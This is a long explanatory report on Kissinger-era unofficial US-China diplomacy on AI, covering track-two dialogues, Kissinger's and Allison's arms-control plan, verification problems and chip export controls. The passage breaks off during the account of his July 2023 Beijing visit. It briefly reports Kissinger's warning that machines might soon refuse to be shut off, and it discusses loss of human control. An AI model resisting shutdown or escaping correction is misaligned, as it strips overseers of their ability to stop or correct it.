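# Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and unofficial diplomacy with China on AI

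## What is unofficial diplomacy, and who were the Americans involved?

In the last years of his life, Henry Kissinger, US secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford, pressed the United States and China to talk about the dangers of artificial intelligence. He made the case in books, articles and interviews, and in July 2023, at the age of 100, he met China's leaders in Beijing. He died that November. Associates from government and the technology industry continued the effort, mainly through a private dialogue with Chinese counterparts. Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and the economist Lawrence Summers led the American side. The two governments held official talks on AI in 2024 and returned to the subject in 2026. It is hard to establish how much the private dialogue contributed to the official talks, because most of the people in a position to know either took part in the dialogue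 or speak for the Chinese government.

### Track one and track two

Diplomats call official talks between governments track one. Track two is unofficial talks between private citizens, often former officials and experts, who may report back to their governments. Joseph Montville, an American foreign service officer, coined the term in 1981. As the scholar Peter Jones explains in *What Is Track Two Diplomacy?*, Montville thought his colleagues' dislike of outsiders was making them overlook something useful. That dislike has a long history. Congress passed the Logan Act in 1799 after a private citizen, a Dr. Logan, went to Paris to discuss Franco-American relations with the French government. Under the act, an American can be imprisoned for up to three years for dealing with a foreign government, without authority, to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. The act is still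 law, though no court has ever convicted anyone under it. Jones regrets that track two came to be called diplomacy, since the participants do not officially represent their countries and their talks cannot replace official ones.

Track 1.5 diplomacy falls between track 1 (official) and track 2 (unofficial). It brings serving officials together with former officials and outside experts, which is how the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) describes its own meetings. The distinction between the tracks is not sharp. Founders Pledge, a charity that makes and advises on grants to such dialogues, reports in *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* that organizers told it each side expects the other to brief its officials afterwards, even if no official attended.

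### How a meeting works

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, in *Historic First*, dates its first dialogue to September 1984. Its Chinese partner was the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), a nominally non-governmental body close to China's foreign ministry. Four decades later, CPIFA hosted the Chinese side of the AI dialogue that Mundie and Summers co-chaired.

The National Committee invites former officials, retired officers, academics and think-tank experts to its dialogue on military security, and it brings back a core group each time so that they come to trust one another. The groups are small; in October 2025, eleven Americans and fourteen Chinese met in Guiyang and Beijing. The Americans also met China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu. At the 2024 round in Honolulu, whose subjects included AI in military modernization, the delegations spent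 an afternoon with the admiral who then commanded US forces in the Indo-Pacific.

The sessions are closed and off the record. Even so, Chinese delegates often read out prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more freely over drinks, according to organizers and participants whom Founders Pledge interviewed. This is one argument for meeting in person and for paying to bring the same people back. Delegates also learn from who attends and who defers to whom.

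Some groups then write down what they agree on. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Track II Dialogues* describes a consensus document that goes to both governments at the end of the session. A recent example is the committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Its signatories asked both governments to agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centers. They also wanted a high-level dialogue, including leading AI labs, on loss of control, meaning a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. They noted that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security," so an American who proposes talks on AI safety and a Chinese official who accepts may have different subjects in mind.

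Serving officials cannot easily work unofficially, because anything they propose may count as their government's position. A retired official can suggest an idea that his government can disown. Private channels can also stay open when governments close theirs, as China did with some mid- and high-level contacts in August 2022 (noted by Outlook India in its report on Kissinger's 2023 visit). Officials sometimes use such channels deliberately. In early November 2023, a week before President Biden was due to meet Xi Jinping, half a dozen senior retired American officers met retired Chinese officers in Beijing. The Americans included a former NATO supreme commander and a former director of the National Security Agency. The Wire China (2024) reported that Pentagon and White House officials had asked the Americans to sound out the Chinese.

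It is much harder to show that any of this changes policy. In *Talking to the Enemy*, written for the research organization RAND, Kaye (2007) compared unofficial security dialogues in South Asia and the Middle East. She found the South Asian ones somewhat more effective, and noted that the lack of progress in official Arab–Israeli talks had held back the Middle Eastern ones. If the same is true of China, private talks need some official progress to feed into, and are least effective when they seem most necessary. The 2025 signatories were more optimistic and said track two was often the only working venue for substantive exchange, but they were describing their own work. Founders Pledge, which also has a stake, is more careful and lists ways that dialogues could help without claiming to have proved that they do.

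### Kissinger's own dialogue, 2009

Kissinger had been running a track two dialogue with China for years before he took up AI. The China-US Track Two High-Level Dialogue began in Beijing on October 11, 2009, according to Beijing Review's *Navigating Sino-U.S. relations beyond diplomacy*, an article in a Chinese state magazine. Kissinger co-chaired it with Tang Jiaxuan, a former state councilor and foreign minister. The Americans also included former secretary of state George Shultz, former defense secretary William Perry and former Treasury secretary Robert Rubin. Premier Wen Jiabao received them the next day, according to Xinhua's *Wen meets Kissinger amid inaugural China-US dialogue* (2009), a report by the state news agency.

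Xi himself hosted the fifth meeting, in November 2015. Shultz and Rubin returned, joined by Stephen Hadley and Thomas Donilon, who had been national security advisers to George W. Bush and Barack Obama respectively. In Xinhua's *Chinese president meets veteran US diplomats* (2015), Xi thanks the Americans for deepening mutual understanding and Kissinger congratulates Xi on his recent visit to the United States. Both Xinhua reports consist almost entirely of such courtesies and don't cover what the delegates said to one another in the closed sessions. Beijing Review notes that Obama made his first state visit to China a month after the 2009 meeting, but gives no evidence that the meeting helped bring about the visit.

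The reports are better evidence of access. Caixin Global (2018) reported that Kissinger met Xi in November 2018 and had already met him several times since 2013. He had become the kind of unofficial intermediary this diplomacy depends on, a private person whom both governments trust enough to carry views between them.

It is not clear that the series continued after Kissinger's death. A "high-level" track two met in Beijing in June 2025 under Wang Chao, the president of CPIFA, and the insurance executive Evan Greenberg of the National Committee, but Fudan University's *Prof. Wu Xinbo Attends the Second Session* (2025) counts it as only the second session, which suggests a new series. The meeting followed the same practices as the earlier ones. Vice President Han Zheng received the Americans, and The Asia Business Daily's *US-China 'High-Level Track 2 Meeting' Held in Beijing* lists among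 the Chinese delegates a former ambassador to Washington, a former deputy governor of the central bank and a former senior official of the party's foreign affairs commission.

### The people

Kissinger was born in Germany in 1923, fled the Nazis as a boy and made his name at Harvard as a writer on nuclear strategy. His secret trip to Beijing in July 1971 prepared the way for Nixon's visit the following year and, eventually, normal relations between the two countries. He later founded a consulting firm whose corporate clients had business in China, which his critics held against him. He kept a standing in China that no other American had. A year after his death, CISS, a security-studies center at Tsinghua University, co-hosted a memorial dinner where the host recalled that Xi had called him "an old and good friend of the Chinese people."

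Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011 and then its executive chairman. He later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and which in 2021 urged the United States to stay ahead of China. He supported both competition and talks with China.

Craig Mundie was Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer for years. He wrote *Genesis*, a book on AI published in November 2024, with Kissinger and Schmidt. After Kissinger's death, Mundie became the central American figure in the unofficial AI channel.

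Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, studied under Kissinger and served as an assistant secretary of defense under President Clinton. He is best known for the "Thucydides trap," his argument that war becomes likely when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. Chinese officials like to hear his views on how to avoid the trap. In June 2025, Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, met him in Beijing and praised his efforts to promote mutual understanding, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with Professor from Harvard University of the United States* (2025).

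Lawrence Summers was Clinton's last Treasury secretary and later president of Harvard. He joined the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in November 2023.

Schmidt introduced Kissinger to the subject at the 2016 Bilderberg conference, an annual private gathering of European and North American politicians and executives, by persuading him to attend a lecture on AI, according to TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*, an interview with both men. Bove (2023), in *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers*, says Schmidt invited Kissinger to the conference itself, but Bove was citing TIME, and Kissinger had attended Bilderberg regularly for decades.

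When Kissinger was invited to speak at Google, Schmidt's company, he called it a threat to civilization because he thought it was dangerous for one firm to control what information people see. Schmidt responded by introducing him to the engineers, then set up seminars of four or five people every three or four weeks. Daniel Huttenlocher, the dean of MIT's college of computing, joined later, and the three men met every Sunday afternoon for a year to write *The Age of AI* (2021).

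Kissinger told TIME that he wanted "a number of little groups" to do for AI what professors from Harvard, MIT and Caltech had done when nuclear weapons were new. He recalled that they had met on Saturday afternoons and come up with the idea of arms control, meaning limits that rivals agree to place on weapons or dangerous technology. Schmidt added that such groups already existed, some of them in China, but that nobody had yet connected them. This was close to a plan for track two on AI, two years before Kissinger raised the subject with Beijing.

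### Hawks, advocates and chips

Many people in Washington thought this unofficial diplomacy was naive or worse. China hawks see China mainly as an adversary that the United States must outcompete or contain, and they distrust agreements with its government. The Aspen Strategy Group, which favors cooperation and runs its own track two dialogue with Chinese counterparts, says it wants to settle conflicts through "diplomacy and dialogue rather than containment and confrontation."

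The two camps can agree that AI is dangerous, but they disagree about verification, the means by which one party checks that the other keeps an agreement, and about whether talks themselves have drawbacks, as hawks believe. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, note a complaint among US policymakers that Washington has to make concessions just to get a dialogue. They favor such talks but add two risks. American participants might reveal how advanced their country's systems are, and they might pass on useful know-how, since some safety techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, also make the model more capable.

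Advocates reply that ignorance of the other side can also do harm. Founders Pledge cites the Soviet biological weapons program. After Nixon renounced such weapons, Soviet officials apparently suspected a trick and built the largest program in history. More contact between experts might have dispelled the suspicion, though nobody can show that it would have. The paper also argues that dialogue is worth having even if it shows only that the other side cannot be trusted, a point that a hawk could accept.

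Chips come up in every one of these conversations. Developers train advanced AI models on thousands of specialized processors, most of them designed in America, and only a few companies in the world can make the chips or the machines that produce them. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to slow Chinese AI with export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Hawks see the controls as Washington's strongest leverage, while Beijing sees them as the first grievance to settle and raises them even with Americans who want to discuss only safety. Chinese participants in the 2025 digital economy dialogue described their country's curbs on rare earth exports as a response in kind. The two delegations agreed that the chip controls had at first hindered Chinese AI developers, who then turned to more efficient methods and Chinese-made chips. Hawks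 conclude that the controls need tightening, while advocates of dialogue conclude that they delay China less than Washington hoped.

### Timeline, 2016 to 2026

- June 2016: Schmidt persuades Kissinger to hear a lecture on AI at the Bilderberg conference.
- November 2018: Kissinger meets Xi in Beijing during the trade dispute of Trump's first term.
- November 2021: Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher publish *The Age of AI*.
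- October 2022: The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- July 2023: Kissinger, aged 100, makes his last visit to Beijing.
- October 2023: Kissinger and Allison publish "The Path to AI Arms Control" in *Foreign Affairs*.
- November 15, 2023: Biden and Xi meet in California and agree to official talks on AI.
- November 29, 2023: Kissinger dies.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold talks on AI in Geneva.
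- November 2024: Biden and Xi affirm that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- October 2025: Trump and Xi meet in Busan, South Korea, and put off several trade measures.
- May 2026: Trump visits Beijing for talks with Xi.
- August 2026: Wang Huning, a member of China's top leadership, receives the American delegates to a track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing, as Xinhua (2026) reported.

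## What did Kissinger want the United States and China to agree on AI?

By October 2023, about six weeks before he died, Kissinger wanted Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to meet in private, compare their fears about AI and appoint a joint group of scientists to advise them. He hoped formal negotiations would follow, but he never drafted terms for them. His first essay on AI, in 2018, had not proposed talks with China, and in 2019 he had doubted that the kind of arms control he negotiated with the Soviet Union would work for AI.

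### Warnings without a policy, 2018 and 2019

In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, a 2018 essay for *The Atlantic*, Kissinger recalled the lecture that Schmidt had persuaded him to hear. The speaker had described a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. Kissinger was troubled that a machine could acquire knowledge by a process no human shared. He feared that AI would misread instructions because it lacked context, and that it would change how people think, as it had changed Go by winning with moves nobody had conceived. He also feared that it would reach correct answers without being able to explain them.

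The essay is philosophical, and in it Kissinger asked the US government only for a presidential commission of "eminent thinkers" to develop a national vision. He noted that other countries had made AI a major national project, but he didn't name China. He also complained that governments were more likely to study AI's uses in security and intelligence than its effects on the human condition.

In February 2019, at the celebrations for MIT's new computing college, the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman asked Kissinger whether his experience with nuclear weapons suggested a similar need to regulate AI. According to *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019), a report in the MIT student newspaper The Tech, Kissinger replied that arms control was a "theory of numbers," in which each side reduced its number of weapons. He said it depended on transparency, which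 "would be very hard to establish" for AI, and that in that situation "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons."

A cyberweapon or a program that plans battles can lose much of its value once an enemy understands it, whereas a nuclear missile still deters an enemy who knows how it works. If so, the United States or China would give up some of its advantage by sharing information before it got anything back, and neither has much reason to go first.

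Kissinger didn't rule out an agreement. Wladawsky-Berger (2019), who attended the event and blogged about it, reports that Friedman closed by asking what would count as success in ten years' time. Kissinger said "We don't have that yet" of concepts comparable to the arms control of fifty years before, but hoped somebody would have developed them by then.

### The Age of AI, 2021

At 97, Kissinger told a German newspaper that the United States needed to keep performing at a high level in AI, but he also warned the United States and China against an all-out conflict fought with AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *Kissinger warns China and US to guard against all-out artificial intelligence conflict*. He held both positions for the rest of his life.

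*The Age of AI*, which Kissinger wrote with Schmidt and Huttenlocher, contains his first real list of things for rivals to agree on. Gardels quotes the main ones in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, an essay on the book for *Noema* magazine. Leaders of rival states should speak to one another regularly. The leading AI and cyber powers should compare their military doctrines, so that each knows the others' red lines. Nuclear states should review their safeguards to rule out cyberattacks on nuclear command and early-warning systems. All of them should find ways to gain time for decisions in a crisis, and humans should have final responsibility for using advanced weapons. The three men also wanted the major AI powers to use diplomacy and the threat of force to stop other actors from acquiring the technology for "unacceptably destructive purposes."

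Most of what Kissinger wanted the two countries to agree on concerned speed. He described a vicious circle to TIME. An attack may come faster than a human brain can analyze it, so each side has an incentive to automate its defenses, but an automatic defense may act on a judgment its owners would never have made. Schmidt wanted mutual limits on how fast such systems run. Glenn (2023), in *Book Review*, written for the US Army War College, counted the need for international agreements among the book's main themes, but warned that readers who knew AI well would find little new in it.

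At a Council on Foreign Relations event that December, Kissinger returned to the difficulty he had raised at MIT. Nuclear technology was "large and could be counted," he said, according to the transcript of the *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021). With AI there was the added concern that warning an adversary about a danger might teach him something he had not yet developed. This time Kissinger wanted the United States and China to talk anyway, and soon. He said such talks had not even begun. When the moderator asked whether China's leaders were open to them, he answered, "I don't know."

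He also said there that no country will accept another country's monopoly in a major technology, a point that bears on the later argument about chips. He said somebody therefore needed to work out a commercial relationship in which each side could have significant capacity without dominating. He thought nobody had ever actively faced that question.

### From the cathedral to The Economist, 2022 and 2023

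On November 16, 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kissinger spoke by video to a forum at Washington National Cathedral. Ignatius reported in his newspaper column *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger* that Kissinger called AI the new frontier of arms control. Kissinger said that without limits, competition over AI was "simply a mad race for some catastrophe." He said that nuclear weapons, though destructive, could not start themselves or pick their own targets. Anne Neuberger, then Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, was also on the panel.

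Kissinger also suggested that Biden begin by telling Xi that the two of them, unlike any leaders before them, could destroy the world by their decisions on this technology, and that neither could gain a one-sided advantage in it. Their first principle should be that "we will not fight a high-tech war against each other." Each government could then set up a small institution to inform its leaders of the dangers, and the two institutions could keep in touch.

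He repeated the idea in more detail the following spring in *The Economist*'s *A conversation with Henry Kissinger* (2023). He recommended that each president name a small group of advisers with rapid access to their counterparts, and that the presidents meet once or preferably twice a year to review the advisers' work. He didn't think climate change would build enough confidence by itself, so he wanted to start with Taiwan, where both sides should quietly lower the rhetoric, and with technology. He said the two governments should take "baby steps towards arms control" and begin by showing each other "controllable material" about what their new technology could do.

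Kissinger said he had already presented the general approach to American leaders and to people in China with access to Chinese leaders. The interview contains no evidence for this beyond his word, though his record of meetings with Xi makes it plausible. He also raised the obvious objection that the Chinese would get much more information than they gave. He replied that the approach might fail, so the United States had to be strong enough militarily to survive the failure.

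### What changed after 2019?

Kissinger still thought the problem was difficult. In his CBS interview that May, which Bove reported, he said that in earlier arms races one could develop plausible theories about how to prevail, whereas AI was "a totally new problem intellectually." But his view of transparency had changed. At MIT he had treated it as something that arms control needs and AI lacks, and by 2023 he was treating it as something that talks could produce.

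Kissinger drew this from his experience in government, where, he told The Economist, he had learned to use arms control negotiations as a way for the two sides to discover each other's military capabilities and thinking. Such talks can also inform officials about their own side's weapons. He recalled a session that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev attended with his minister of production. When Kissinger began to discuss what the weapons could do, the minister made so much noise that the Soviets took him out, and when they brought him back he did it again. The Americans later wondered whether even the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, knew the capabilities of the weapons he was negotiating about.

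The danger had also changed. In the same interview, as Bove (2023) reported in *Henry Kissinger says the U.S. and China are in a...*, Kissinger said that machines could soon be able to refuse to be shut off, deferring to "genius scientists" who, he said, knew more than he did. Loss of control weakens the case for secrecy, because if the other side's AI might escape its owners and harm everyone, their ignorance of how to control it is no longer an advantage to you. Kissinger did not put it this way, but it would explain how he could keep his 2019 description of the problem and drop the conclusion.

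### The plan of October 2023

Kissinger set out his view most fully with Graham Allison in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023). The two wrote that they had spent two years discussing AI with leading figures in the industry. They began with a failed proposal from the nuclear age. In 1946 the United States proposed giving its atomic weapons to a new United Nations authority and forbidding every country to build its own. Gromyko, then the Soviet representative at the UN, rejected the proposal, and three years later the Soviet Union had the bomb.

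They saw the same mistake in three current proposals: Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause in AI development, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's demand for control by a global governmental body. Each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They wrote that no great power had ever given up a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival.

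That is a little too strong. Nixon gave up biological weapons while Kissinger was his national security adviser. But Nixon had nuclear weapons to fall back on, and a hawk could take the Soviet response as a warning.

Their own plan started from the claim that the United States and China were the only AI superpowers, because no other country had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most advanced models. This gave the two countries "a narrow window of opportunity" to agree on guidelines. The plan called for Biden and Xi to talk privately, perhaps right after the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. (The two did meet there, though the article may not have influenced what they agreed.) Each leader should say how he personally assessed the risks of AI, what his country was doing to prevent potentially catastrophic uses, and how it was making sure that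 its companies didn't export those risks.

Kissinger and Allison proposed that the presidents then create an advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists and others who had thought about AI's implications. They modeled the group on track two diplomacy, with members chosen for their judgment and fairness but not formally endorsed by their governments. They said their discussions with key scientists in both governments, whom they did not name, made them confident that this would be productive.

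Meanwhile, Kissinger and Allison wanted the United States to regulate AI at home. They asked the president and Congress for a national commission of former leaders from business, Congress, the military and the intelligence agencies. It would propose mandatory safeguards, including continuous assessment of the computing power needed to train advanced models and tests for extreme risks before any company released a new one. They cited the commission that Schmidt had chaired as the precedent. They also wanted every company able to train such models to set up a group to study the human and geopolitical consequences of AI.

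Governments would negotiate formally only after this, starting with the countries that had advanced AI programs. The goal was an international framework and an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites.

This last step differs from the global body they had just rejected in what it would control. The 1946 authority would have owned the weapons, while the IAEA owns none and mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. The countries that had the bomb first kept it. An AI agency on the same model would leave the United States and China in the lead and mostly inspect other countries.

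### Does the nuclear analogy survive its own exceptions?

Kissinger and Allison listed three differences between AI and nuclear weapons, and wrote that these were at least as significant as the similarities. Each one complicates a different part of their plan.

Unlike the atomic bomb, AI is being built by private companies, so two presidents can promise each other only what they can make their companies do. The proposed national commission was meant to deal with this problem, which is why Kissinger and Allison wanted discussion at home before talks abroad, although they also thought it was not too early to start talking to China. Allison was more pessimistic the next year. In *The National Insecurity of AI* (2024), written after an Aspen Strategy Group workshop, he called nationalizing the leading AI companies "sheer fantasy." Without a catastrophe, he expected Washington to have no more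 success in limiting AI over the coming decade than it had had with social media. If he was right, an American president could have offered Xi little beyond a description of what American companies had chosen to do. Xi has more power over Chinese companies, so the two promises would also have been unequal.

The second difference is that AI is digital, while nuclear weapons are physical objects that take a large industry to produce. Limits on nuclear weapons became possible where each side could check what the other was doing. AI advances in laboratories and in people's heads, and its use is hard to observe. This doesn't affect the proposals for private conversation and an advisory group, since neither requires verification. It seriously weakens the proposal for an agency like the IAEA, because the IAEA can measure uranium.

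Kissinger and Allison wanted restraints in place before countries built AI into their security systems and before machines began to set their own objectives, which some experts expected within five years, or by about 2028. Nuclear arms control took decades. The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty followed in 1968. An AI agency that took as long as the IAEA would arrive in the mid-2030s at the earliest. On Kissinger and Allison's timeline, most of the restraints would therefore have to come from the informal steps, but they said little about what those steps should produce.

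The most convincing parts of the plan resemble a Cold War episode that Allison returned to in 2024. American engineers invented permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right codes. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because a rogue Soviet officer with a nuclear weapon would threaten Americans. Washington did not have to verify that Moscow was using the locks, since Moscow wanted them for its own safety. The same may be true of some AI safety methods. But as Guest and Williams pointed out, some safety techniques also make a model more capable, whereas an electronic lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

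### What would verification need to check?

Cold War inspectors could count missile launchers by satellite, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance. The promises Kissinger wanted on AI would be harder to check, though not all for the same reason.

The promise that humans will make the final decision to use advanced weapons would be hard to verify. An inspector would have to examine the software in a country's command system, which is among the last things any military would show a rival, and know that nobody had changed it after the inspection. Satellites can identify a missile silo on every pass, but software can change in minutes. A control room where a human makes the decision also looks much the same as one where the human approves whatever the machine recommends.

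A promise that no company will release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, poses a different problem. The tests that Kissinger and Allison wanted before each release would produce evidence, but the other government would have to trust the results or run the tests itself. To run them, it would need access to the model, which would reveal a good deal about how advanced the model was, the same objection Kissinger raised in 2019.

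Limits on training are the most promising case, because training requires chips, which are physical objects. Kissinger told The Economist that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, cost so much to build that there could be perhaps ten in the world, and a number that small could be counted. He and Allison proposed that Washington continuously monitor computing power, but as a domestic rule. They didn't suggest that the two countries inspect each other's data centers.

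Counting chips would still measure only what a country could do, since the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. The two delegations to the 2025 digital economy dialogue agreed that Chinese developers have learned to do more with fewer chips. If so, any limit based on hardware would allow more capable AI every year.

In an interview with the Carnegie Council, Paul Scharre, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, cautioned against applying traditional ideas of arms control to AI, including the analogies of arms race and deterrence. Kissinger might have agreed with much of that. He proposed starting with exchanges that need no verification, but did not say how the two sides would move beyond them.

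### Can Washington contain China's AI and ask for its help?

Kissinger and Allison's article noted that China lagged in making advanced semiconductors, but did not mention the export controls the United States had been using for a year to keep it behind. *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023), a commentary published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist* during the San Francisco summit, addressed this omission. It considered it unlikely that Washington could persuade Beijing to help build a new nonproliferation system while running a counter-proliferation policy aimed at China.

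They argued that "containment" had come to mean two incompatible things. One is the Cold War policy of denying a rival the technology it needs. The other, which they took from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, is keeping dangerous AI under control for everybody's sake, as governments try to do with chemical and biological weapons. Denying China technology gives it a reason to withhold the cooperation that the second kind of containment requires. Beijing had already responded to U.S. chip controls by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. They suggested starting with the Australia Group, an alliance of countries that coordinates controls on the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons, and adding AI models that could help people build such weapons. That would be easier to arrange, partly because China is not a member.

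Kissinger's 2021 remark about monopolies suggests that he saw the difficulty. He went further with The Economist, warning that a country which monopolized the knowledge in these models and then relied entirely on power was "likely to destroy the world." But at the 2021 event Schmidt, his co-author, called the first Trump administration's restriction on advanced chipmaking equipment "a good decision." So the two men most closely associated with the idea of AI talks did not share a position on the policy that Beijing objects to most.

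Allison replied to a broader criticism from the skeptics the following year. Many American strategists, he wrote, considered it "a fool's errand" to discuss AI risks with China while they were still confused about the risks themselves. He answered that the United States and the Soviet Union were as hostile as any two countries have ever been, and neither understood nuclear technology well when they first discussed it, yet they found "islands of shared interests." Each would have preferred to be the only nuclear power, but the next best thing was to have only two, so they worked together to stop the weapons from spreading. He did not think cooperation required the United States to compete less. He reported that the American national security community almost unanimously believed the country must stay ahead in AI, and he assumed that Xi wanted the same for China.

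This only half answers the Australian objection. Rivals can compete and cooperate at once, and the Cold War offers an even closer parallel than the ones Allison chose. Washington and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc for decades, and Washington still negotiated the nonproliferation treaty with Moscow. But by 1968 the Soviet Union had had the bomb for nearly twenty years, so the treaty protected a position it already held. The chip controls are meant to stop China from reaching such a position. American officials told Ignatius that Beijing would not discuss limits on nuclear weapons until it had reached parity with the United States and Russia. If it takes the same view of AI, it will be least willing to make a deal while it is behind, which is when Kissinger and Allison thought a deal was possible.

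### Genesis and a skeptical reader

Schmidt and Mundie finished *Genesis* at Kissinger's dying request, according to The Washington Times (2024). Much of the book returns to the philosophical worries of 2018. The three men preferred that no AI surpass human intelligence unless its developers had aligned it with human values. But they did not think one culture should set the morality of machines that another relies on, so each country's systems would have to learn different rules. An agreement between Washington and Beijing on this basis would have to cover dangers and exclude values.

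The book went further on institutions than the article had. In *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, a review for *The Spectator*, the former State Department official Reiss (2025) describes two of the book's proposals, a supranational body that could license and regulate the facilities that produce AI, and a protocol between the United States and China for jointly managing the dangers. The first is hard to reconcile with the article's case against bodies that override national sovereignty. Since Schmidt and Mundie completed the manuscript, it is not clear how much of the idea was Kissinger's. At an event on November 18, 2024, Schmidt still drew heavily on Kissinger's Cold War experience for his recommendations on AI, according to Russia Matters, a Harvard website.

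Reiss admired the book but doubted that either proposal would work. He asked how a licensing body would ensure compliance and punish violators. He judged the official talks of 2024 unproductive and thought the November pledge to keep humans in the nuclear chain of command fell "miles short" of what the dangers required. He also made the Australian point that the United States was trying to slow China down by denying it the best chips. The three authors thought the world had a decade "at most" to get things right, and conceded that a balance among competing states would take a "Herculean effort."

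He also doubted whether other states would accept a subordinate position forever, even if Washington and Beijing came to terms. The nonproliferation treaty dealt with the same problem through a bargain. Countries that gave up the bomb received a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise, which the nuclear powers have not kept, to pursue disarmament. A similar bargain on AI would presumably offer access to the technology's benefits. Reiss asked whether members that wanted to use AI to suppress dissent would still get those benefits. China would be one of the two governments running the system, so it is hard to see who would refuse them.

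## What access did Kissinger get in Beijing in July 2023?

In July 2023, three months before he and Allison published their plan for AI, Kissinger met China's defense minister, its top diplomat and Xi Jinping on successive days. No American official who visited that summer saw all three. But Chinese media mentioned AI only in their reports of the second meeting, and gave it one sentence at most.

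### Arranging the trip

The trip surprised the press, but the Biden administration knew about it in advance. Hansler and Atwood reported for CNN in *Henry Kissinger meets with China's top diplomat and sanctioned defense minister* that, according to a senior State Department official, Kissinger's team had told the administration in early June about its plans. Later that month, Chinese officials raised the visit with Secretary of State Antony Blinken over dinner with Foreign Minister Qin Gang in Beijing, and pointed out that they were eating in the room where Kissinger had dined in 1971.

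A source familiar with the visit gave the South China Morning Post a similar account for *Henry Kissinger's 'heart-to-heart' talks with Xi Jinping in China*. The source said that preparations had begun at least two months earlier, and that Kissinger wanted franker conversations than official visits usually allow so he could understand the thinking of China's leaders. Bloomberg reported in *Kissinger Meets China Defense Chief in Pursuing Closer Ties* (2023) that it was his first known visit to Beijing in four years.

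The visit overlapped with one by John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy. Radio Free Asia noted in *Kissinger meets China's President Xi* that some people saw a snub to Kerry. The newspaper's source called the timing a coincidence and said Kissinger had made his plans well before Kerry announced his. The early June notice to Washington makes that believable, but Beijing still decided who would see each man and when.

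### July 18: the defense minister

Li Shangfu was the most surprising of the three hosts because he had been refusing formal talks with his American counterpart. The United States sanctioned Li in 2018, when he ran the Chinese military's equipment department, over purchases of Russian fighter jets and air-defense missile equipment. China made him defense minister in March 2023, and the Biden administration repeatedly said it was not considering lifting the sanctions, according to UPI (2023).

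Beijing had cut high-level military contacts in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. It now described American sanctions as an obstacle to restoring them. It turned down a meeting between Li and Lloyd Austin, the US defense secretary, at a security forum in Singapore, where they spoke only briefly. Blinken tried and failed to restore the contacts in June.

Li then met Kissinger, who was 100 and a private citizen. Global Times' *Chinese defense chief meets Kissinger* (2023) is based on the defense ministry's statement. In it, Li complains that some people in the United States have failed to move in the same direction as China, and that relations are at their lowest point since the two countries established ties. Kissinger replies that he has come as a friend of China and that neither country can bear the consequences of treating the other as an adversary.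 He also asks the two militaries to communicate more. *Country's path of peaceful development boon for world* (Jiang, 2023) reports the same exchange in China Daily, another state newspaper.

Neither report mentions AI, but the ministry chose what to publish and may have left it out. If Kissinger did not raise it, he missed an obvious chance, since the two militaries would have to carry out much of what he wanted, including any limit on how fast automated defenses act.

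In Washington that day, a reporter asked whether it was a problem for an American to meet an official under sanctions. State Department spokesman Matthew Miller said he did not understand the meeting to violate them. He added that Austin himself could properly meet Li, according to the transcript of the U.S. Department of State's *Department Press Briefing* (2023). The sanctions therefore did not legally prevent the two defense chiefs from talking. Beijing was withholding the meeting to protest against the sanctions.

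Receiving Kissinger made the protest more effective. In Bloomberg's *China enlists Kissinger to translate as US talks hit brick wall*, Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, said Li's meeting with an American whom Beijing considered friendly and reasonable implied that the US government's position was the reason the militaries were not talking.

A Chinese professor, Li Haidong, went further and told Global Times that the visit had at the very least helped to normalize communication between the two sides. He said this on the day of the meeting, before any military channel had reopened. The first signs of reopening came three months later. Associated Press' *China and U.S. appear to restart military talks despite disputes over Taiwan* (2023) cited Chinese reports, not yet confirmed by Washington, that the Pentagon would send an official to an international gathering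 run by China's defense ministry. By then China had removed Defense Minister Li Shangfu from office, which ended the dispute over the sanctions on him. His removal is a simpler explanation for the thaw than anything Kissinger said to him.

### July 19: Wang Yi, and the one mention of AI

Wang Yi ran the office of the Communist Party's foreign affairs commission, which made him more powerful than the foreign minister. He told Kissinger that it was impossible to transform China and even more impossible to contain it. He said American policy needed "Kissinger-style diplomatic wisdom" and Nixon-style political courage.

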